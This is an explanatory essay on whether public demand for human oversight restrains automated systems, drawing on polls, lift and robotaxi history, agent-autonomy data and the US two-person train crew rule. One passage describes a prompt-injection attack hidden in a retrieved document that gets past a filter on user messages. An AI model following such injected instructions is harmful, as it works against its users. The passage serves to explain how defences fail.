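# Does public demand for human oversight restrain automated systems?

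## What is being claimed, and what would count as reliable restraint?

Human oversight is any arrangement by which people monitor, approve, correct or stop an automated system. A controller who can halt a driverless train provides it, and so does a doctor who checks a computer's reading of a scan before acting on it. The idea is older than modern AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to separate fields: aviation, where a pilot has to prevent unintended harm; the debate over autonomous weapons, where a person has to authorise the consequential act; and machine learning, where people's corrections help to train the system. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to notice anomalies, interpret the outputs and override them. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept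 a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

People generally tell pollsters that they want a human in charge of automated systems. The dispute is over whether this demand has any effect on those systems.

### The claim and its two senses

The strongest form of the claim is that people dislike machines that no human controls, and that they act on this dislike as buyers, voters, workers and regulators. Buyers will refuse the product, voters will punish a government that allows it, workers will strike against it, and regulators, who answer to the same public, will withhold the licence. A company that wants to sell its machine therefore has to keep somebody in charge of it. People don't need to organise or understand how the machine works, as long as the dislike is widespread and the company cannot avoid all of these groups at once. Proponents can also point to lifts, trains and airliners,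 which kept a human operator long after engineers could have automated much of the job.

The claim is true only if public demand itself causes the restraint. A delivery robot that stays off the pavement because its sensors fail in the rain is not evidence for it, and neither is software that behaves well because its makers tested it properly for reasons unrelated to that demand.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their reason is firms' self-interest more than the public's wishes, so they could be right that people will stay in control even if public demand doesn't restrain automated systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect the opposite,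 because firms that keep strict oversight would probably lose to firms that give it up.

"Restraint" covers two different outcomes. Restraint on use means that nobody deploys the system, or that its owner deploys it only in limited ways. Restraint on misbehaviour means that somebody prevents a deployed system from doing harmful or unauthorised things, or catches it and stops it. A society can achieve one without the other. A city might keep robot taxis off its streets for a decade while its benefits office sends out automated debt notices that no official reads. Another city might allow the taxis everywhere and supervise them well. Both kinds of restraint can also occur in one hospital. In the radiology example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist who overrides a wrong reading restrains misbehaviour, while a committee that limits the tool to certain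 groups of patients restrains use.

The two can even conflict. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that both the organisations deploying a system and the people subject to it may wrongly assume that a human operator will catch every anomaly. If people worry less for that reason, the promise of oversight gets the system deployed. Axios reported in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) that technology executives were promising there would always be humans in the loop, but that nobody had settled who those humans were or what the loop was.

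### In, on and over the loop

The usual vocabulary gives the human one of three positions, roughly as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) sets them out. A human *in the loop* approves each action, like a customer who must tap "confirm" before a banking app sends money. A human *on the loop* watches and steps in when needed, like a driver using cruise control with a foot near the brake. A human *over the loop* sets the goals and reviews the overall results, like someone who programmes the heating in October and looks at the bill in January.

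Forms of human oversight differ in what happens if the human falls asleep. Money that needs approval to be transferred stays in the account, a car on cruise control continues at the same speed, and the heating runs as programmed, with any mistake showing up later on the bill. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use the example of a gate and a switch. A process needs a human to pass the gate, but it runs without one if the human's only role is to throw the switch when needed. They observe that a widely used scale of automation crosses this divide between two adjacent levels without marking it. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. A company in a hurry may need only a small software change to move from level 5 to level 6, which removes the requirement for human approval.

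One machine can involve all these positions at once. The car in Baum and Laux's example waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, so people can influence the braking only through settings fixed beforehand. Usage also varies. Baum and Laux count such advance settings, and periodic review, as being on the loop, while *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) follows an older EU vocabulary in which the human with ultimate authority is "in command".

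Requiring a human in the loop to approve every decision is the strongest arrangement if that human is attentive. But a person who clicks "approve" without looking is rubber-stamping, and Baum and Laux deny that such a person is an overseer at all. Darapaneni and colleagues list weaknesses in the other positions: a human on the loop may grow less vigilant, and a human over the loop may discover harm to individuals late.

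Overseeing a machine also differs from directly controlling it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for what people do before or during operation to prevent a failure, such as building in hard limits or holding a real-time veto. "Oversight", in their narrower sense, mostly happens afterwards or at the level of policy. Auditors find failures, appeal bodies correct them, and liability gives managers a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight therefore needs some form of control to act through if it is to prevent failures. Some systems, such as the low-level automation in a car's fuel injection, run too fast for anyone to supervise, so the only possible control is what engineers build in beforehand.

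The distinction matters for public demand because a person who says "a human should be in control" probably imagines someone who can stop the system, but a legislature can respond with an audit and a complaints procedure. These are also human oversight in the broad sense, but an audit comes too late to stop the act that prompted it.

### From a wish to a stopped machine

For public demand to restrain a deployed machine, five things have to go right in a row:

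1. People want oversight.
2. The wish becomes pressure: they refuse to buy, or they vote, strike, sue or protest.
3. The pressure changes a purchase, a rule or a company's policy.
4. An overseer gets the time, information and authority to act.
5. The overseer catches the fault.

Restraint on use can depend on fewer steps. If nobody buys the machine, or a regulator refuses it a licence and can enforce the refusal, no overseer has to catch its errors.

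Effective oversight takes more than the formal power to override a system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, gives four conditions: the system offers a means to intervene, the operator has the relevant information, the operator has real freedom to override, and the operator's intentions fit the role. It adds that organisations have to allow enough time for review. Poland's employment service shows how oversight can fail without such conditions. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

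Even an overseer with time and authority can fail at any of several steps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. If a radiologist notices an odd reading but wrongly judges it harmless, the patient is no better off than if the radiologist had never looked.

An invented example shows how losses build up along the chain. Suppose each of the five links holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then holds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328). Making one link perfect raises that only to 41%. For the chain to hold 90% of the time, every link would have to hold about 98% of the time.

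But public demand can act through more than one route. Suppose consumer choice, legislation and company policy each provide an independent chain with about a 33% chance of holding. The system goes unrestrained only if all three chains fail, which has a probability of (1 − 0.328)³ ≈ 0.30, so at least one holds about 70% of the time. Much of the disagreement about public demand arises because optimists focus on how many chains there are and pessimists on how many links each chain needs.

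The 70% figure is too high, though, because real channels share links. All three begin with the same public demand, and if they share only that link, the figure drops to 64%. If they also end with the same overseer, who has the same backlog whether the job came from a statute or a customer's contract, then only the middle links are separate and the figure is 49%. Channels that always fail together are no more reliable than one channel, at 33%.

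Secrecy or money could make boycotts and voting fail together. The EDPS points out that people do not always know that an automated system is making decisions about them, and people who do not know cannot boycott the system or vote against it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from replacing people can use the proceeds to shape both policy and public opinion.

Engineers meet the same problem when they combine technical safeguards. Darapaneni and colleagues, also using made-up rates, give the example of a company chatbot whose users type in malicious instructions. Three layers of defence that stop 60%, 70% and 50% of such attacks together let through only 6%. But when the attacker hides the instructions in a document that the chatbot retrieves, the filter on users' messages only lowers the attack's success rate from 80% to 76%, because it doesn't check the document. They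 add that layers built from the same family of models tend to miss the same attacks. Similarly, having three channels of public pressure helps little if only one can affect a particular machine. Consumers, for example, can't refuse to buy a system when the buyer is a police force.

Dependence *within* a single chain, by contrast, can help. A scandal may make people angrier, legislators quicker and the overseer's boss more supportive at the same time. If the five links always held or failed together, the chain would hold 80% of the time instead of 33%. But success at one link can also weaken the next. Once a rule requires a human checker, the public may consider the matter closed, and the EDPS warns that organisations can skimp on testing a system because they expect its human operators to catch any faults.

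### How reliable is reliable enough?

No single percentage can define reliable restraint. The EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention calls for oversight in proportion to the risk, with formal and fail-safe processes where people's rights are in serious danger and lighter ones elsewhere. Baum and Laux concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", but the stakes determine at least what kind of number to ask for.

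When failures are small and reversible, a success rate is a sensible standard. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud, which banks sometimes catch as it happens and sometimes later, in time to reverse the payment. They suggest measuring this sort of supervision as coverage × detection × remediation. A team that reviews every case, spots 90% of the faults and repairs 90% of those fixes 81% of all faults. If it reviews one case in ten with equal skill, it fixes about 8%. A restraint that works 70% of the time may be good enough, provided that somebody fixes the rest without too much expense or effort. Complaints and scandals about the failures also help lead people to demand better.

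A "reversible" decision can still do harm before a human reverses it. The EDPS mentions systems that pick out people for arrest, where officers release a suspect once a human has looked at the case. The human check corrects the mistake, but only after the police have arrested the wrong person.

When one failure could be catastrophic, the chance of at least one failure across all the occasions on which it could happen matters more than the average success rate. A restraint that holds 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred independent occasions. To lower that chance to 1%, it would have to hold 99.99% of the time on each occasion. The invented chains above fall far short of this. If each channel holds 33% of the time, it would take twelve fully independent channels to reach 99% on just one occasion.

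After-the-fact remedies do not count as reliable restraint either. Manheim and Homewood judge that reviews, liability and incident reports cannot by themselves prevent a loss of control over an AI system. These remedies are useful for learning, but the lessons help only if there is a next time. Even Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception to their optimism for a company so large that its failure might bring down much else, since the market's eventual punishment of the company would be little consolation. When a system's failure could be that severe, public demand has to take effect before the system runs, either by keeping it out of use or by getting limits built in and a competent person assigned to oversee it.

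## Do people want a human in charge, and do they insist on one when they choose?

For public demand to restrain automated systems, people must first want oversight. Economists distinguish a *stated preference*, what people say they want, from a *revealed preference*, what their choices show. On human control, the two often differ. Large majorities tell pollsters that a person should be in charge, yet nearly everybody rides in lifts with no operator, and a growing number ride in cars with no driver.

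### What people tell pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled Americans about AI in September 2026. About 8 in 10, including most Republicans and most Democrats, said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an AP report in the Los Angeles Times. *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*, in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, put the figure at 81% and the sample at 2,140 adults, interviewed between 24 and 28 September.

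"Human control" is a vague term, so surveys about particular decisions are more informative. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 American adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Of these, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. But fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised whom to hire, lend to, admit to college, release on parole or treat first. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% would keep AI out of it altogether. The respondents came from online panels, not a random draw, and may be more at ease with technology than people who don't answer online surveys. The researchers weighted the sample to match the population, but weighting can't fully correct for any such difference.

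For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March and asked them to suppose it were proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human does. Even then, 81% preferred to rely on both a human and the AI, while 14% preferred a human alone and 3% the AI alone. No more than 5% of any age group, income bracket or party chose the AI alone. In the same poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and set their schedule. People were more divided about the military's use of AI to select targets, which 51% opposed and 36% supported.

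Attitudes look similar in Switzerland. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022, and about 1,500 others in the summer of 2023, the same questions before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Respondents chose who should make each of seven decisions, from spotting fake news to releasing a prisoner: a human alone, a human with advice from AI, an AI whose decisions a human always checks, or an AI alone. Averaged over the seven decisions, support for a human alone rose from 18% to 26%, while support for an AI alone slipped from 8% to 7%. Support for an AI whose decisions a human checks fell from 30% to 26%, which accounts for much of the increase for a human alone.

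By the second wave 45% of the respondents had tried ChatGPT, so acceptance did not grow with use. The survey shows that opinion moved but can't show why, because the two waves sampled different people and much besides ChatGPT happened in the seventeen months between them. Answers also depended heavily on the decision. In the second wave about 40% wanted only humans involved in high-impact decisions such as hiring, diagnosis or prisoner release, well above the average.

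### What the questions leave out

Quinnipiac's question attached no price or delay to the second reader, so the 81% who chose "both" gave up nothing by doing so. In a real hospital, the radiologist charges for the reading, and the scan may wait for days in a queue. If the human reading added $60 and a week, some of the 81% would surely still choose it, but the poll doesn't show whether that would be most of them or a tenth. Nor did anyone tell respondents that a person who overrules a more accurate tool can make the result worse, so "both" may be less safe than it sounds.

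Questions about competition with China show how much it can matter whether the wording includes a trade-off. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults conducted with YouGov between 16 and 18 September, found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most also think the US must develop it faster than China. It isn't obvious how to do both. In the AP-NORC poll a few days later, only 45% called competing with China highly important. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that when 1,001 registered voters had to choose in December 2025, about 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. But those voters were choosing between two general attitudes, and they weren't told what they would give up in jobs, prices or military power by being careful.

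How strongly people want human control is harder to measure than whether they want it. Someone who calls it "very important" when a pollster brings it up may not think about it again for a year. One way to check is to let people raise the subject themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high, and Pew asked them to give the main reason in their own words. Of that group, 17% named people's ability to control AI, which is about 10% of all adults (0.57 × 0.17 ≈ 0.097), compared with the 8 in 10 who endorse control when a pollster asks about it. A larger share of the group, 27%, said that AI erodes human abilities and connections.

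The 10% is a low estimate of concern about control, since people could give only one main reason and some of the others, such as misinformation, overlap with control. But other evidence also suggests that control isn't the public's first worry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* describes research in which voters, asked to choose, leaned towards economic disruption as a greater worry than AI falling out of human control. People also judge AI's effect on their own lives less harshly than its effect on society. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that 57% thought AI was bad for society, while 50% thought it was good for them personally. Someone with both opinions could vote for restrictions and still use AI products.

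Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, came closer to a realistic choice. They showed each of 777 American participants one of four scenarios that required assessing a person's risk, such as the risk that a borrower will default. Participants rated how acceptable it would be for a human to make the assessment and how acceptable for an automated system. The table gives the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

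| Decision | Human | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage terms | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance premium | 49% | 48% |

The preference for a human over a machine was statistically significant in every case except insurance. But people who prefer a human don't necessarily trust the human very much. Participants rated the human poorly for prison sentences, where many feared that anger, sympathy or prejudice would sway the decision.

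The researchers then made participants choose between desirable properties of the automated system. When the choice was between accuracy and equal treatment, 75% to 80% chose accuracy in the prison, mortgage and insurance scenarios, even though it came with moderate or strong bias. That suggests people will give up a value they hold once they see what they would lose by keeping it. But the biased system in the example favoured brunettes, which probably troubled people less than racial bias would have. Participants also never had to choose between accuracy and having a human, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy people would sacrifice to keep one.

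### The lift without an operator

The lift is the usual example of a technology for which the public insisted on a human operator and later stopped insisting. In the popular account, automatic lifts were available by about 1900, but passengers walked out when they saw nobody at the controls, so building owners went on paying operators for another half century. Then New York's lift operators went on strike in September 1945. Owners whose buildings had stood idle ordered automatic lifts, and manufacturers won passengers over with advertisements, recorded voices, an emergency telephone and a red stop button. NPR, the American public radio network, told roughly this story in a 2015 broadcast, *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, drawing on the lift historian Lee Gray. People who expect the public to get used to driverless cars have often repeated it since.

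Parts of the popular account are well documented. Some 15,000 building workers, including lift operators, doormen and porters, walked out in New York that September and kept a far larger number of office workers from their desks for several days. Push-button lifts had also existed for decades. The evidence that passengers' fear slowed their adoption is much weaker. It consists mostly of anecdotes about people backing out of lifts, and the popular account includes no passenger counts, surveys or sales records to show how many people refused to ride or for how long.

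Technical limits could also explain the delay. Early push-button lifts completed one call before responding to another. That was good enough for private houses and small blocks of flats, where people did ride without an attendant, but it could not have handled the morning rush in a skyscraper. There, operators directed by a dispatcher in the lobby spread the cars among the floors and kept the crowd moving. Machinery that could do the same for a whole bank of lifts became available only around 1950, when Otis, by its own account, installed the first fully automatic system of this kind in a Dallas office building. If fear had been the main obstacle, one would expect residents of small blocks to have refused to ride without an attendant too.

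The strike is also slightly odd as evidence about public demand. It showed owners that their operators could shut a building, which gave them a reason to get rid of operators whatever passengers felt. Passengers had little say, because they didn't pay the operator separately or choose between staffed and unstaffed lifts at different rents, and the only alternative to the lift, even on the twentieth floor, was the stairs.

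The lift shows that people can come to accept a machine without an operator so completely that they forget it ever had one. It is poor evidence that strong public demand for operators delayed automatic lifts for fifty years. The stop button may be the most useful detail for the question of human control. It let passengers halt the car themselves, which is a modest form of being on the loop.

### Afraid of robotaxis, and riding in them

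Driverless taxis offer better evidence, because the same country has both polls and ridership figures. InsideEVs reported that in a 2025 survey of 888 people by AAA, the American motoring organisation, 61% were afraid of self-driving vehicles, 26% were unsure and 13% trusted them, up from 9% the year before. According to AAA Western and Central New York's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025), 74% of the drivers surveyed knew about robotaxis and 53% said they would not choose to ride in one.

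A more recent survey with a larger sample was no more favourable to driverless cars. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults. Seventy-one per cent said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable in a driverless car, and only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, its best month there so far. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) takes the ride count from data that the state's regulator publishes.

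These facts are compatible because a company can build a large business out of a small minority. If each rider took one trip a week, about 1% of California's 39 million people would be enough to account for all those Waymo rides. Nationally, the 7% who told Pew they would be very comfortable amount to something like 18 million adults. The frightened majority does nothing to restrain the company merely by staying out of the cars, because a boycott works only if the company needs the people who are boycotting.

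It is unclear how many Americans have ridden in a robotaxi. Pew found 5% in February. Cox Automotive, which sells services to the car trade, later found 18%, as reported in Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Some growth is likely, but Cox's figure is probably too high, because 18% would be nearly 50 million adults and robotaxis operate in only a dozen or so cities. The two surveys may have used different samples or questions.

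In both surveys, people who have ridden in a driverless car are much happier with the idea. Among Pew's riders, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of people who had never tried it. Cox found that 83% of riders thought better of the technology afterwards, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). These results don't show that a ride would change everyone else's mind, because the riders chose to take one. Someone who books a robotaxi in San Francisco for fun was probably not among the most frightened to begin with. Pew's comparison can't separate the effect of the ride from existing differences between riders and everyone else. Cox did ask whether opinions had changed, but only among people willing to ride.

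A cyclist who would never ride in a robotaxi can still be hit by one. Economists call harm that falls on people other than those who decide an *externality*, and refusing to buy doesn't prevent it. In a 2026 poll commissioned by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 81% said they were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars (*New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The group campaigns for regulation, so it has an interest in a high number. Only a rule, a lawsuit or a protest could turn this kind of concern into pressure on the company.

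### How much control satisfies people?

Psychologists have watched people make choices with money at stake, rather than imagine them as in a poll, and have found two tendencies that look contradictory.

The first is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than a person would. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and earned more for accurate ones. They could rely on a statistical model or on human judgement. Those who had first seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, including many who had seen it beat the human forecaster. Participants were more tolerant of errors when a person made them.

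*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, looked for a remedy. Participants had to predict high-school students' scores on a standardised test. After learning that a model's forecasts were off by about 17 percentile points on average, they chose between using the model's forecasts and using only their own. In the first experiment, about a third chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each one by up to 10 points.

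The second experiment varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecast. Under half chose the model when they couldn't change it, and around 70% chose it when they could. Whether they could move the forecast by 10 points, 5 points or only 2 made hardly any difference, even though a 2-point adjustment can do very little to correct a model that misses by 17. People wanted some control over the result but didn't seem to care much about the amount.

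This finding is encouraging for anyone trying to persuade reluctant users to adopt a good algorithm. Participants who could adjust the model used it more, and they forecast better as a result because their unaided guesses were worse than the model's. The finding is less reassuring if we hope that demand for control will restrain bad algorithms. If a 2-point adjustment satisfies people nearly as well as a 10-point one, a company can meet that demand with a slider or a button that hardly affects what the machine does.

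The opposite tendency is *algorithm appreciation*. In a 2019 paper of that name, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or the future chart position of a song, gave them advice, and let them revise their estimates. People moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from another person. The effect was weaker when people chose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and among professional forecasters.

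The two findings are more compatible than their names suggest. In Logg's experiments, participants gave the final answer and chose how much of the advice to use. In the 2018 experiments, aversion dropped once participants could change the algorithm's answer. Seeing errors also matters, and Logg's participants mostly got no feedback about the algorithm's mistakes. So people seem willing to rely heavily on a machine as long as they keep some say in the outcome and have not just seen it fail. However, all of these experiments used low-stakes numerical tasks, and people may well be less comfortable with an algorithm that decides their own parole.

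### From approving every step to watching

An AI agent is an AI system that plans a series of actions, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages, and carries them out with software tools. Its users repeatedly decide how much control to keep, so their habits are good evidence of how much control they prefer in practice.

Much of *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a February 2026 paper from Anthropic, concerns Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. Users can stay in the loop by approving its actions one by one, or they can switch on automatic approval. New users ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

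Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they had not lost interest in control. New users stopped it partway through about 5% of its turns (a turn is the work between one instruction and the next), and experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners check each action in advance and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. On this reading, users move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight as they gain experience.

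That interpretation is plausible, but it is favorable to Anthropic, which sells the agent. Not every interruption stops the agent from doing something wrong. Anthropic found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and some did so because the agent was taking too long. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more carefully. And people who dislike working with an agent tend to give it up before their 750th session, so the experienced group is mostly people who like working with one.

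An agent with automatic approval has no overseer whenever its user looks away. Users interrupt 9% of turns, but even taken at face value, that figure doesn't show how many of the other 91% they watched.

People say they want a human in charge, but their behaviour contradicts the simplest version of that wish. People who would never let AI make a final loan decision unsupervised will let it make hundreds of small decisions on their own computer, presumably because they expect to notice a mistake and undo it. People evidently also use AI despite worrying about it, since the Rutgers survey found that 48% of daily users describe themselves as worried.

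### Did the demand fade, or did the machines meet it?

People may stop asking for an operator because they never wanted one very much. Or they may have wanted to avoid being hurt, taken the operator as a sign of safety, and dropped the request once the machine seemed safe. If the demand was weak, it does little to restrain machines, because makers of unsafe ones need only wait for people to get used to them. But if people stopped asking because safety satisfied them, their demand did restrain machines, by forcing makers to build better ones.

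A fair amount of evidence about cars supports the second view. Among people who had never ridden in a robotaxi, 64% told Cox that they would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, as Marketplace reported. In the poll for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns, which suggests that they don't insist on a driver for the driver's own sake. Waymo claims to be significantly safer, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or worse injuries than human drivers over the same distance, in an analysis of more than 220 million miles, according to Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*. This is the company's own figure and applies only to the areas where it operates, but the cars would still be safer even if the true reduction were much smaller.

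Public opinion has not followed the safety record very closely. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that American drivers grew more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways over those years and less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars. Yet in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI drives worse than people was seven points lower in 2026 than in 2023, mostly because more people now consider the two about equal. The same survey found that people feel more knowledgeable about AI than they did two years ago and are more likely than a year ago to think it does more harm than good. Riding safely in an automated vehicle seems to reassure people much more than hearing about the technology does.

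Waymo's driverless cars still get remote guidance from staff in the US and the Philippines, and 79% of respondents to the Advocates poll wanted safety standards for people who do such work. Some of the earlier demand for a driver may have become a demand for competent remote staff.

Use can also grow because people have no practical alternative, regardless of how safe a system is or how much they want human oversight. Nearly a third of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires them to use AI. Their use doesn't show that they have overcome their doubts, just as taking a lift to the twentieth floor doesn't show that a passenger trusts it.

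For decisions about people, however, greater accuracy may do little to satisfy the demand for a human, since 95% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted a human reading their scan even after hearing that the machine was better. Many of Bosri's participants wanted somebody who could consider what the data leave out, such as a borrower's bad year or a prisoner who has changed. One of them wrote that "any final decision made by a machine is a bad decision", an objection that a lower error rate would not address.

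We also can't judge from behaviour how firmly people hold this view, because they seldom get to choose. Banks decide whether software assesses loans, and employers decide whether it sorts job applications. Applicants may not find out, which is perhaps why about three quarters of the Rutgers respondents wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose its use. Someone who objects can look for a bank that works differently, if there is one, but someone facing a parole decision can't go elsewhere.

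The evidence from choices therefore covers only part of what people say they want. When people use a machine themselves, and would notice and suffer from its failures, many stop approving each step after it has worked well for a while, but keep some way of stepping in. Whether they would take control back after a bad failure is a separate question. Hardly anyone has had the chance to refuse machines that other people use on them or that drive past them in the street, and people's wish for a human in charge of those machines can have an effect only through employers, courts, regulators or governments.

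## When have rules kept a human operator at the controls?

People who live beside a railway can't choose how many crew members ride on passing trains, so if they want a second one, they need a rule. Freight trains, airliners and driverless road vehicles make a useful comparison because in each case technology threatened to replace a person at the controls, the people who do that job organised against it, and a public authority could withhold a licence, certificate or permit. This permission is a *chokepoint*, a step that a technology can't avoid and where someone can block it.

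### The second person on American freight trains

The average American train had a crew of about five in the 1960s and two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). No federal rule set a minimum crew size during those decades. The two who remain are an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who is in charge of the whole train, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

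In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Another oil train caught fire at Casselton, North Dakota, later that year, and its larger crew helped keep the fire from getting out of control. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety in the US, asked a committee of railways, unions and others whether crew size affected safety. The committee couldn't agree. In March 2016 the FRA proposed a minimum of two people per train, with exceptions for operations it considered low-risk.

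Of nearly 1,600 public comments, 1,545 (about 97%) supported some kind of crew requirement, according to the 2021 court opinion in *Transportation Division v. Federal Railroad Administration* (FindLaw). Commenters argued that the work was too much for one person, that new technology would complicate it further, and that irregular shifts made fatigue more dangerous for someone working alone.

In May 2019, under a new president, the FRA withdrew the proposal anyway. It found that its safety data did not establish that one-person trains were less safe, and that neither 2013 accident was directly connected to crew size. Ronald Batory, who then ran the agency, considered the anecdotes in the comments weaker than the information from the railways' trade association, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. That information included a study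 the association had commissioned. The FRA also declared that its decision overrode crew-size laws in nine states.

In February 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the withdrawal. The judges had no doubt that the FRA could drop its own proposal, but by trying to override state law it had in effect authorised one-person trains nationwide, without giving notice or answering commenters' safety concerns. Washington, California and Nevada won the case. The court dismissed the unions' petitions because the unions had their headquarters outside its territory, FreightWaves reported in *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size*. The ruling allowed a Washington law requiring two people on most trains to take effect, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

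The FRA, by then under President Biden, proposed a two-person rule again in 2022. It received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour, and issued the final rule, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, in April 2024.

Support in the comments was therefore almost as lopsided when the FRA dropped the rule as when it adopted one. The change of administration and the court ruling that made the agency re-examine its evidence explain the different outcomes better than the comments do. The comments also aren't a representative sample of public opinion, because people chose whether to write in and the unions had campaigned for the rule for years. The near-unanimity shows that supporters were well organised, but not how many Americans had thought about train crews.

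The comments did matter as evidence, because American agencies have to consider serious objections and explain their decisions, and a court can overturn a rule if they don't. An engineer's account of a near miss can therefore help a rule survive in court in a way that a thousand identical letters of support can't.

### What a railway must show to run with one person

The 2024 rule allows one-person trains in some cases, depending mainly on the size of the railway and what the train carries.

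| Operation | What the railway must do |
|---|---|
| Smaller railway that had run one-person trains for at least two years before the rule took effect | Notify the FRA and meet safety conditions; hazardous cargo may continue |
| Smaller railway starting one-person trains without hazardous cargo | Notify the FRA and meet the same conditions |
| Any of the largest railways, or a smaller one starting to carry hazardous cargo with one person | Get the FRA's approval first |

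The conditions include plans for accidents and radio failures, and an alerter in the locomotive. An alerter sounds an alarm if the engineer has done nothing for a while, then brakes the train if nobody responds.

To get approval, a railway must submit a detailed risk assessment, which the FRA opens to public comment for 60 days. The agency must grant the request if it finds the operation "as safe or safer" than one with two people, and it normally decides within 120 days. Approved railways must report on safety every year.

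The railways told the court that this standard was virtually impossible to meet. Railway Age's editor-in-chief similarly said the rule made one-person trains "extremely difficult, if not impossible", as Luczak reported in *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions*. The court's majority said the railways' suspicion was speculation. The FRA had also loosened the rule after consultation. Its 2022 draft would have banned one-person crews from carrying hazardous materials altogether. But the exception will be hard to judge until a large railway submits a strong case and the agency decides it.

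### Does the second person make a train safer?

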